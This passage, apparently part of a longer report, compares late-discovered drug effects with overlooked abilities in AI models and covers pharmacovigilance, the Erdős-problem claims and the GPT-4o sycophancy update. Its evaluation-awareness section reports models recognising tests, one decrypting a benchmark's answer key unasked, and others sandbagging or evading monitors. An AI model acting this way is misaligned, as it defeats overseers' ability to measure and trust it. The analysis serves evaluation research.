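On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the real level of ability from both kinds of model, but steering, in which researchers alter the numbers inside a model while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only further training recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods generally helped. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend further training wherever testers have enough access, but many outside testers can only send prompts to a model that runs on the developer's computers.

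These experiments show that a well-known method can fail completely on an ability known to be present. They do not show what share of natural abilities testers miss, because a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. The researchers hid each ability with brief training, which more brief training may easily reverse. But when they used circuit-breaking, they deliberately made the ability resistant to discovery, which developers have no reason to do in ordinary training.

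Another limit is that researchers can hide an ability only if they already know how to make the model show it. Nobody had hidden GPT-3's arithmetic ability in 2020, but testers underestimated it because they had not thought to ask the model for its steps. An experiment that locks abilities behind passwords can compare known methods, but it cannot measure what all of them miss.

### When failure can set an upper limit

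Developers often want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, which requires an upper limit on its ability. The model's failures in tests normally give no such limit, but they can support one if several conditions all hold.

1. The test tasks must be close enough to the real danger, or to an easier part of it, that a model that fails them would also fail at the dangerous task.
2. The testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people they stand in for. That means comparable skill, time, tools and money, and knowledge of every technique that those people could use.
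3. The model must not be doing worse in the test than it would in real use, whether because it refuses, imitates a less capable human, or deliberately holds back.
4. The model and the methods available to its users must stay the same for as long as the conclusion is supposed to apply.

The first two conditions are hard to meet, but possible for some dangers. A developer worried about individual criminals could employ a large team of experts and give them a generous budget. If that team fails for months, a lone amateur with the same model is unlikely to succeed. The argument is much weaker if the likely attacker is a government with more experts than the developer. It is also weaker if the team is limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and an attacker can buy 50 million for $10.

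To meet the third condition, testers can train the model on similar tasks and reward it for doing well. This works only if the model also performs poorly on the training tasks, the people or programs grading its work can tell a weak effort from a strong one, and the training removes the weakness. Grading is easy when the task is to break into a computer, but much harder when a model is better than its graders or when its best strategy is one that no human would use or think of demonstrating. A model that deliberately held back could also avoid trying good strategies during training, so the training would never reward them.

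The fourth condition is the hardest to meet after release, because users keep improving their methods. A team of testers can represent a known group of attackers using today's techniques, but not everyone who will publish a better prompt or scaffold over the next five years. The model may also change without getting a new name. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, including the version AISI had tested earlier.

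One response is to make the conclusion temporary. The developer tests the model with the best current methods, watches for new ones, and repeats the tests before the old results become unreliable. Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures introduced while the measured ability is still below the dangerous level. To choose the buffer's size, the developer has to guess how much future improvements will add. If a larger token budget alone can raise a model's horizon from 2 hours to 14, a buffer that allows only for a doubling is too small for a test with the lower budget.

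Repeated testing protects people only if the developer can act on a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it when somebody discovers a dangerous new way to use it. If the company has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the downloaded copies, so its tests before release would have to allow for every technique people might invent while those copies remain in use.

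## How a suspected effect is confirmed or refuted after release

Once a drug or an AI model is in general use, much of the evidence about it comes from people who were not testing it, such as a doctor who reports a strange reaction or a user who posts a surprising answer. Such a report may be the first sign of a real effect, or it may be a coincidence. Medicine has several ways of telling the difference, and some of them also work for AI models.

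### Voluntary reports of side effects

Regulators look for signals in the reports that doctors and patients send them, but most reactions are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked for reactions systematically and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% were unreported. For specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was still 85%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, for example, is an often fatal reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's reporting programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 episodes over six years.

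Regulators cannot multiply the number of reports by a fixed factor to get the true number of cases, because the ratio varies by type of reaction. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction and found that the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. Fatal reactions seemed to be less under-reported than others. Databases of reports also do not record how many people took each drug without trouble, so they cannot show how common a reaction is.

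### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators can still ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple measure of this using British data. Suppose a database contains 1,000 reports about a new drug and 500,000 about all other drugs:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
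|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 499,000 | 500,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/1,000) / (1,000/500,000) = 0.02 / 0.002 = 10

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.2% of the reports about other drugs. This tenfold difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely.

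Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects all reactions equally. If doctors had sent in only half as many reports of every kind about the new drug, the figures would be 10 out of 500, and the ratio would still be 10. But if a newspaper story led doctors to report twice as many liver failures, the figures would be 40 out of 1,020, and the ratio would rise to almost 20 even though the drug had harmed no one else.

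Evans and colleagues counted a pattern as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and chi-squared, which measures how far the numbers depart from chance, was at least 4. In the example, chance alone would produce about two reports of liver failure, and five would meet all three conditions. If headaches make up 10% of the reports about other drugs, chance would produce about 100 headache reports for the new drug, and it would take about 200 to reach a ratio of 2. Eighteen extra reports would raise the ratio from 1 to 10 for liver failure, but only to 1.18 for headache.

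Doctors are also less likely to suspect a drug when the patient's problem is common. Few would report an elderly patient's heart attack as a reaction to a painkiller, so voluntary reports were a poor way to discover that the painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks.

When Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports, they found 481 signals. On further evaluation, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, which shows that the method can find real effects. Another 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or about 82 signals, needed more investigation. Only these could have been new discoveries, and some were presumably false alarms.

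### Searching medical records for many effects

Health systems' records avoid some of these problems because they include patients who had no reaction, and they list illnesses whether or not anyone suspects the drug. Researchers can also use them to look for benefits.

One large search of this kind concerned GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that curbs appetite and slows digestion. The best known is semaglutide, sold as Ozempic. Doctors first prescribed these drugs for diabetes and later for weight loss. Ziyad Al-Aly and two colleagues used US Department of Veterans Affairs records to study people with diabetes. They compared 215,970 who had started a GLP-1 drug with people who had started one of three other kinds of diabetes drug, and with 1.2 million who had continued their usual care. They followed these patients for a median of 3.68 years and examined 175 health outcomes.

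ACP's *GLP-1 receptor agonists show effects on substance disorders, infections* (2025) reports that GLP-1 users had a lower risk than the usual-care group for 42 outcomes, including addiction, seizures, infections and dementia. They had a higher risk for 19 outcomes, including arthritis, kidney stones and inflammation of the pancreas, and no significant difference for 114. Most of the apparent benefits were risk reductions of about 10 to 20%, according to WashU's *Study identifies benefits, risks linked to popular weight-loss drugs*.

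The researchers counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. If the drugs had no effect on any of the 175 outcomes, about nine results would be expected to be significant by chance. The researchers found 61, so chance can't explain most of them. The search also found effects that trials had already established, such as nausea and fewer heart attacks.

A more serious problem is that patients and doctors had chosen the treatments. People who start a new drug may be wealthier, more motivated or under closer medical care than people who don't, and any of these could reduce their risk of many diseases. Doctors might also hesitate to start a forgetful patient on a new injection, which would make the drug appear to prevent dementia. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but motivation usually isn't recorded. A huge sample makes the estimate more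 precise but doesn't reduce this bias.

*Phenome-Wide Risk Evaluation of GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use in Type 2 Diabetes* searched other American health records for effects on 239 outcomes. It matched each patient who started a GLP-1 drug with a similar patient who started a different diabetes drug. GLP-1 users had about half the epilepsy risk of patients on one of the alternatives, which agrees with the finding about seizures in veterans. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, but doctors chose the treatments in both studies, so the same bias could have affected both.

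### Shingles vaccination and dementia in Wales

Sometimes an administrative rule divides people almost as fairly as a coin toss would. Wales began offering a shingles vaccine, Zostavax, on 1 September 2013. People born on or after 2 September 1933 could get it for at least a year, but anyone born earlier never became eligible. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to test whether the vaccine affected dementia, which its trials had never measured.

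Only 0.01% of people born a week too early ever received the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. People born a week apart should otherwise differ little in health, wealth or motivation. The researchers therefore used regression discontinuity to compare dementia diagnoses on either side of the cut-off, 2 September 1933. They fitted a line showing how the risk changed with date of birth and looked for a jump at that date.

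Over seven years, being eligible reduced the chance of a dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points. Fewer than half of the eligible people had the vaccine, so its effect on those who did must have been larger. The researchers estimated that effect by dividing the drop in dementia diagnoses by the rise in vaccination. With the figures above, this gives 1.3/0.472, or about 2.8 points. Their own estimate was 3.5 points, because they used a narrower range of birthdays for that calculation. A 3.5-point reduction is a fall of about 20% in the risk of dementia.

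The researchers checked this result in several ways. The same method reproduced the vaccine's known effect on shingles. They generally found no effect on other common diseases, although they would have expected one if the people on one side of the line were simply healthier. They also found no jump in dementia at 2 September in other years. Adjusting for visits to the doctor hardly changed the result, which is evidence against the possibility that people who avoided shingles were diagnosed less often because they saw their doctors less. Death certificates from England and Wales also showed about 5% fewer deaths from dementia among people who had been eligible.

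The estimate is still imprecise, because the data were compatible with a reduction of 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect appeared mainly in women, and the estimate is for people vaccinated at about age 80 with a vaccine that Britain has since replaced.

The same group found a similar result in Australia, where a free vaccination programme had its own age limit (*Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence*). In *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease*, they returned to the Welsh data and found fewer diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, and fewer deaths from dementia among people who already had it. *VZV reactivation, immune remodeling, and dementia risk* reviews five studies that all point in the same direction but measure different quantities, so their results are hard to combine into one estimate.

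This is much better evidence than the GLP-1 search provides for any single outcome, because an unmeasured difference between the groups could mislead the researchers only if it appeared suddenly at the cut-off date. It also shows that researchers can discover a delayed benefit that no individual patient could notice. But they needed an unusually sharp rule, good records and a specific question, and few drugs can be studied with all three.

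### Promising signals that failed in trials

Hormone therapy shows how wrong a well-supported signal can be. Doctors had prescribed oestrogen for menopausal symptoms since the 1940s, and many came to believe that it also prevented heart disease. In 1991, researchers running the Nurses' Health Study reported on 48,470 postmenopausal American women. Those taking oestrogen had 44% fewer heart attacks and deaths from heart disease than those who had never taken it. Oestrogen also improved cholesterol levels, which could plausibly explain the difference.

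In 1998 a randomised trial called HERS tested oestrogen with a second hormone, progestin, in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. Over about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then tested the same combination in 16,608 generally healthy women. Its investigators stopped the trial early, in 2002, mainly because of breast cancer. They had counted 164 cases of heart disease among the 8,506 women on hormones and 122 among the 8,102 on placebo, so the treatment seemed to raise the risk by 29% rather than lower it by 44%.

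Women who chose hormones were on average healthier and better off than those who did not. The way researchers had counted also mattered, because if hormones caused heart attacks soon after women started them, a survey of current users would miss victims who had already died or stopped the treatment. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Miguel Hernán and colleagues made much better use of the nurses' records by following women from the time they started hormones. Over the whole period the apparent benefit almost disappeared, and in the first two years the risk was 42% higher among women who had started hormones, though that figure was very imprecise.

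A more recent example is semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug. Animal research and the records of patients with diabetes or obesity had suggested that GLP-1 drugs reduced the risk of dementia. The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, ran two trials in 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's disease and announced in November 2025 that both had failed, as Halsey (2025) reported. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports that after two years, patients in one trial had worsened by 2.3 points on a standard scale of dementia symptoms, whether they took semaglutide or a placebo. In the other trial, they had worsened by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo. According to Alzheimer Europe's *Novo Nordisk announces topline results from the Evoke and Evoke+ trials*, the company said that the drug had still improved biological markers of the disease.

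These trials don't entirely refute the signal. They tested whether semaglutide slows Alzheimer's disease in people who already have it, while the records suggested that it might prevent dementia. A drug could prevent dementia without slowing Alzheimer's disease once someone has it. But anyone who had listed "treats Alzheimer's disease" as a newly discovered effect would have had to remove it.

Such lists can contain many errors even when the individual studies are unbiased. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects of existing drugs and 50 of them are real. If their tests detect 80% of real effects, they will find 40. If 5% of the other 950 look significant by chance, the list will also include about 48 false discoveries, so more than half of it will be wrong. Bias like that in the hormone studies would make the list even less reliable. A list of surprising abilities that users have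 reported in AI models deserves similar caution.

### Reports from users of AI models

Reports about AI models mostly appear on social media, in blog posts and in the press. Volunteers and non-profits also collect reports of harm in incident databases. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should do more of this work, because outsiders have little access to companies' data. It cites the EU's AI Act, which requires some companies to report serious incidents. Like drug regulators' databases, these systems are designed to record harms, and nobody has to report that a model has an unexpected ability.

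A report about a model can be much more informative than one about a drug, because anybody with access to the same model can try the prompt if the report includes it in full. But a screenshot may leave out earlier messages, personal settings or information the product has stored about the user. People also post an impressive answer without the many dull ones that came before it. A thousand enthusiastic posts are therefore a good reason to test an ability, but little evidence that it is reliable.

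### Usage logs

Records of past conversations, which OpenAI used to simulate new releases, can also show how people use a model that is already public. They contain failures as well as successes, and they cover people who would never post about their experience.

Privacy is a difficulty, since users type in medical problems, business plans and other people's secrets. Stein and colleagues mention two solutions: asking users to donate their conversations, and analysing conversations in ways that hide who said what. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing the second. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see only these descriptions, and only for groups above a minimum size. In a million conversations with Claude, the most common uses included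 programming, education and business, but small groups of users wanted help interpreting their dreams or playing Dungeons & Dragons.

This is a good way to learn that people have started using a model for something its developer did not expect, but it doesn't show whether the model does it well. Thousands of people may ask for dream interpretations even if none of the interpretations are correct. The minimum group size also hides rare uses, including any ability that only one person has discovered so far.

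Access to usage data is also limited. Stein and colleagues point out that the company that hosts a model and the companies that build applications with it may each hold only part of the data, and that they have commercial reasons not to share it. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can run it on their own machines, and nobody has a complete record of what they do with it.

### Controlled re-tests

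Re-testing a model can resolve many questions that remain after reading reports and logs. Suppose a gardener reports that a model identified a rare plant disease from a photograph. A tester could repeat the prompt to rule out luck, and reword it in several ways in case the gardener's wording gave away the answer.

The original photograph and its diagnosis may have been in the model's training data, so the tester also needs new photographs of plants that a laboratory has diagnosed. The tester should switch off the model's web access to separate what it can recognise from what it can look up. Some of the photographs should show healthy plants or common diseases, because a model that named the same rare disease every time would also have impressed the gardener.

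If the original questions can't be replaced with private ones, testers can write new ones like them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which researchers had measured the benefit of step-by-step prompting. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about as well on both sets, so their ability was real.

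A re-test like this might take an afternoon, while the results of a large trial of propranolol for haemangiomas came seven years after the first report. A re-test can show that a model has an ability and estimate how reliably it performs the chosen tasks. But if the re-test fails, the tester may have left out something that mattered in the original conversation. A re-test also can't establish that an answer is new to the world, which caused trouble when people began asking models for original mathematics.

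### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that lists each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had marked the problems as open because he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post. A few days earlier, his colleague Sébastien Bubeck had described a similar result correctly, writing that GPT-5 had found a 20-year-old solution to a supposedly open problem.

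GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that Bloom, who knew the subject well, had missed. They were hard to find, partly because mathematicians may describe the same problem in quite different terms. About two months after the model's release, users had discovered that it was very good at searching the mathematical literature. Weil mistakenly reported this as a different and more impressive ability. To expose the error, somebody had to read the answers and see where the proofs came from. Re-running the prompt would not have been enough, since GPT-5 might well have found the same papers again.

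Within three months, a model did solve an Erdős problem. In January 2026 two amateur mathematicians used GPT-5.2 Pro, released by OpenAI the previous month, to find a proof for problem 728. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. The original wording had a loophole that allowed a trivial answer, so people first had to work out what Erdős had meant. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it answers the intended question or that nobody has published it before.

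Google DeepMind provided something closer to a count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Its researchers ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the proposed solutions that had survived automatic checks, and the number of discoveries shrank at every step:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposed solutions graded by experts | 200 |
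| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions that the system found by itself | 5 |

The other eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Anyone who had announced all 200 proposed solutions as new would have exaggerated the number of new results by a factor of 40. Still, five were new, and sceptics might have expected none after the embarrassment of the previous October. The researchers thought these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were very hard. Later in 2026, however, AI systems proved results that generations of specialists had tried and failed to prove, so a lack of earlier attempts could not explain all of AI's success in mathematics. The false announcement of 2025 was good evidence that people needed to check such claims more carefully, but it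 gave little indication of what models would be able to do a year later.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

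OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. Before the release, the new version had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

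Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. The company gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to their vague unease.

The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard in this case because people often enjoy flattery, and a flattering model may score higher on a test of whether users like it. OpenAI had also begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, and it believes this weakened the influence of the signals that had limited sycophancy. User approval was a surrogate endpoint, and it improved while the outcome OpenAI cared about got worse.

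The discovery concerned a propensity, not a latent capability. Any earlier version of GPT-4o could have written gushing praise if a user had asked for it. The update changed how often the model did so unprompted. A single screenshot therefore proved little, because even a well-behaved model will occasionally flatter somebody. To confirm the change, testers could send the same ordinary messages to the old and new versions many times and have people grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

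Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and be willing to block a release because of testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. These changes would probably have stopped this update, but they will also delay some harmless ones, because a tester's suspicion, like many other signals, can turn out to be false.

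## Where the comparison between drugs and AI models fails

The flattering version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, because OpenAI could restore the old version. A drug company cannot undo a dose that a patient has already taken. Some differences between drugs and AI models, like this one, make late discoveries rarer or less harmful for models. Others make them more likely, and one has no counterpart in medicine.

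### Repeated tests on a changing product

A company can't shorten a 24-week drug trial by spending more money. But a tester who can pay for enough computers can run a thousand copies of a model at once, all starting from the same files and instructions, so a thousand ten-hour attempts take ten hours in total. The tester can then change one word of the prompt and keep everything else the same, which no investigator can do with patients.

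This weakens the comparison wherever trials missed an effect because they had too few patients or too little time. It helps much less with abilities nobody knows how to ask for, as GPT-3's arithmetic showed. Some tests also still need people. To measure how much a model helps physicians, researchers have to recruit physicians, which involves many of the costs and delays of a drug trial.

When doctors gave propranolol to babies with haemangiomas in 2008, they were using the same molecule that heart patients had taken in the 1960s, so decades of experience with it still applied. AI products change much faster. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

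Outside testers of Fable 5 could not always be sure which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, explains that when the safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A tester who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work, as if some patients in a drug trial had received an older drug without the investigators noticing.

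Constant change makes late discovery more likely in some ways and less likely in others. New tools and prompts give people more chances to find something that the original tests missed, and they make old test results unreliable sooner. But developers replace their models quickly, so users have far less time to explore each one than doctors had with propranolol. Some abilities will still be undiscovered when developers retire a model. That may not matter much, since the model's successor will often have the same abilities and people will test the successor too.

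### Effects that appear only on request

A model's abilities are easier to overlook than a drug's effects, because ordinary use may never reveal them. Rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks in people who took it for joint pain, whether or not anyone was studying their hearts, so every patient provided a little evidence of the effect. A model's ability to identify an author usually has no effect until someone pastes in a text and asks who wrote it. Even a billion ordinary prompts may include none that would reveal a particular ability.

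An overlooked ability is also less dangerous than an overlooked side effect, at least while nobody uses it. Rofecoxib caused thousands of deaths before doctors understood the risk, but a model's ability to help design a weapon does no harm until someone asks for that help.

This reassurance is weaker for models that work by themselves on long tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes what Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two questions, after ordinary searches had failed, the model inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. It tried to do so 16 more times without success. Nobody had asked it to. As people give models more freedom, more abilities will probably appear unprompted, and in that respect models will become more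 like drugs.

Users of AI models also have more reason than patients to hide what they discover. A patient who develops a rash rarely gains anything by hiding it, whereas someone who discovers that a model can break into a bank's computers has a strong reason to keep quiet. A company that finds a profitable use may do the same. The abilities that people publicise are therefore likely to be harmless and entertaining ones, such as playing chess or working out where a holiday photograph was taken. People who take drugs illicitly are a partial exception, since they may also hide the effects they notice.

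A regulator that learned of a dangerous ability in an AI model might be right to keep it secret for a while. Stein and colleagues warn that information collected about incidents and misuse could help malicious people. A warning about a drug's side effects seldom carries that risk.

### Recalling a drug and withdrawing a model

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, recounts that the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. More than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the remaining 234 gallons.

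A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can withdraw it far more easily than a drugmaker can withdraw a drug. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company restored them on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). A host can also try to block one dangerous use and leave the rest of the model available, whereas people taking terfenadine had to switch to another drug to get the same benefits without its danger to the heart.

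A late discovery is often easier to deal with for a hosted model than for a drug, but much harder if the developer has published the model's parameters, also called weights. Pills run out or expire, while people can copy published weights indefinitely and run them where the developer can't monitor them.

### Models that recognise a test

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, because their expectations can affect the results. The drug itself acts the same way inside and outside a trial. But a language model's answer can depend on whether its input looks like a test.

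Williams and colleagues measured how easy it is to recognise tests. They collected records of GPT-5.2 at work, some from real conversations and some from traditional tests of its abilities and behaviour, and had separate copies of the model judge where each record came from. The copies classified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test.

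This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 held back on the tests. The researchers had asked the copies to look for signs of a test, but the model doing the work may never have considered whether it was being tested. Most of the signs were obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copies mistook for tests came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Students who recognise an exam usually try harder, and awareness of a test can also make a model look better than it is. When Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, it found two answers that it might otherwise have missed.

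A model that seems to know it is being tested may only be reacting to the format of the prompt. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell tests from real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.71, and people had scored 0.82 in earlier work. When the format of the prompts no longer gave away their purpose, one of the better models, a version of Google's Gemma 2, fell from 0.68 to 0.51.

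*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, they found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the type of test. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations and detected none in capability tests.

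If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in the internal calculations of six open models. In every model, they found a pattern that distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no mention of a test, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which responses would contain one. Counting these mentions could therefore miss most of the tests that models detect, though the internal pattern may partly reflect the format of the prompts.

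Most of the evidence that models act on such cues concerns propensity. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only because they were being tested, telling them that the situation was real should not have lowered compliance. Both messages may just have made the request seem more serious.

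Finding a hidden ability requires evidence that a model did worse than it could have. Anthropic describes a search for such evidence in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's pre-release tests. An automated grader read a random sample of test transcripts, and researchers reviewed the 20 it rated most suspicious. In four of them, the model had found a way to cheat but decided against it, even though this lowered its score.

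Only one case looked like deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. The model had gained access to the correct answers to a forecasting task and could have submitted almost perfect predictions. It submitted less accurate ones because, according to its written reasoning, a perfect score would look suspicious. The lower accuracy apparently served to hide cheating rather than ability, but Anthropic still found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier models.

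Newer models can probably do this more skilfully. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform without its monitors detecting it, though this finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in *Claude Mythos*, thinks it would be very hard for a model to disguise a large amount of sandbagging across so many different tests, but that some fairly simple strategies could still get a badly behaved model through them.

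Testers can check for hidden ability by giving a model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as real use. If the model does much better on the disguised version, the obvious test underestimated it. Testers can also train the model further on similar tasks, a method that has recovered abilities researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Refusals are easier to deal with. In some tests of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's score, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

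For now, a model recognising that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test, but one that behaves well during a test may behave differently elsewhere. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra were much less useful because the model was often aware of being tested.

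### Objections to the argument from drugs

The evidence for latent capabilities is also largely anecdotal. People remember the chess player and the writer whom Claude recognised, but they rarely write about abilities that users looked for and didn't find. This makes it hard to estimate how common latent capabilities are, though one well-documented case is enough to show that they exist. AISI's finding that models solved some hacking tasks only with a larger token budget is better evidence, but it can't provide a general rate either, since the field was chosen partly because larger budgets were likely to help.

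Tests also often make models look better than they are, so someone who knows only that a released model surprised its users could reasonably guess that it disappointed them. But tests that overestimate models on average can still greatly underestimate some of their abilities. A company deciding whether a model could help a terrorist should worry more about underestimates than overestimates, while the reverse is true for a company deciding whether to replace its accountants with a model.

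Perhaps the most important objection is that a gap in testing is no evidence that a dangerous ability exists. If nobody has tested whether a model can do something, we have simply learned nothing about it. Suppose that, before any testing, experts put the chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability at 10%. A test that would detect the ability half the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance is now:

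(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

If there is a 10% chance that a model has an ability, and a test that would detect it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. Without a test, it stays at 10%. A weak test provides little reassurance, but its weakness can't raise the chance above 10%. People who cite the limits of testing as a reason for alarm therefore need a separate reason to think the ability is likely.

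A small chance of harm may still justify precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether that was sensible depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, and on how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

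Finally, many supposed discoveries about old models are achievements of new systems. The small model that relied on a handmade collection of exploits is one example, and several of the best-known discoveries came within days of a new model's release. Excluding such cases still leaves step-by-step prompting as a discovery about old models. The distinction matters a great deal for counting latent capabilities, but hardly at all for defending a hospital's computers, because an attack is equally harmful whether the skill came from the model or the software around it.

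### What a count for AI models would need

Williams and colleagues knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour across four releases. Their study is perhaps the closest thing to a count of late discoveries about AI models, but it covers only a few models from one company over less than a year, and it concerns misbehaviour rather than ability. It is far from comparable to the studies that followed hundreds of drugs for a decade or more.

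The drug figures can't be used to estimate how many abilities of AI models remain undiscovered. In the study by Downing and colleagues, 32% of new drugs had a safety event, but that figure depends on what the FDA considers worth announcing, and no agency issues equivalent notices about AI abilities. The 57% in the study that von Hippel co-wrote is the share of new uses that clinicians discovered. That share could be the same whether each drug had gained one new use or a hundred, so it couldn't provide the estimate even if models were exactly like drugs.

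A proper count would start with a list of models chosen without regard to what people later discovered about them. Choosing models because of famous discoveries would guarantee a high rate. Researchers might include every general-purpose model that the ten largest developers released from 2024 to 2026, and count each substantially updated version separately. They should also report separate results for hosted models and models with published weights, because outsiders can study models with published weights for much longer.

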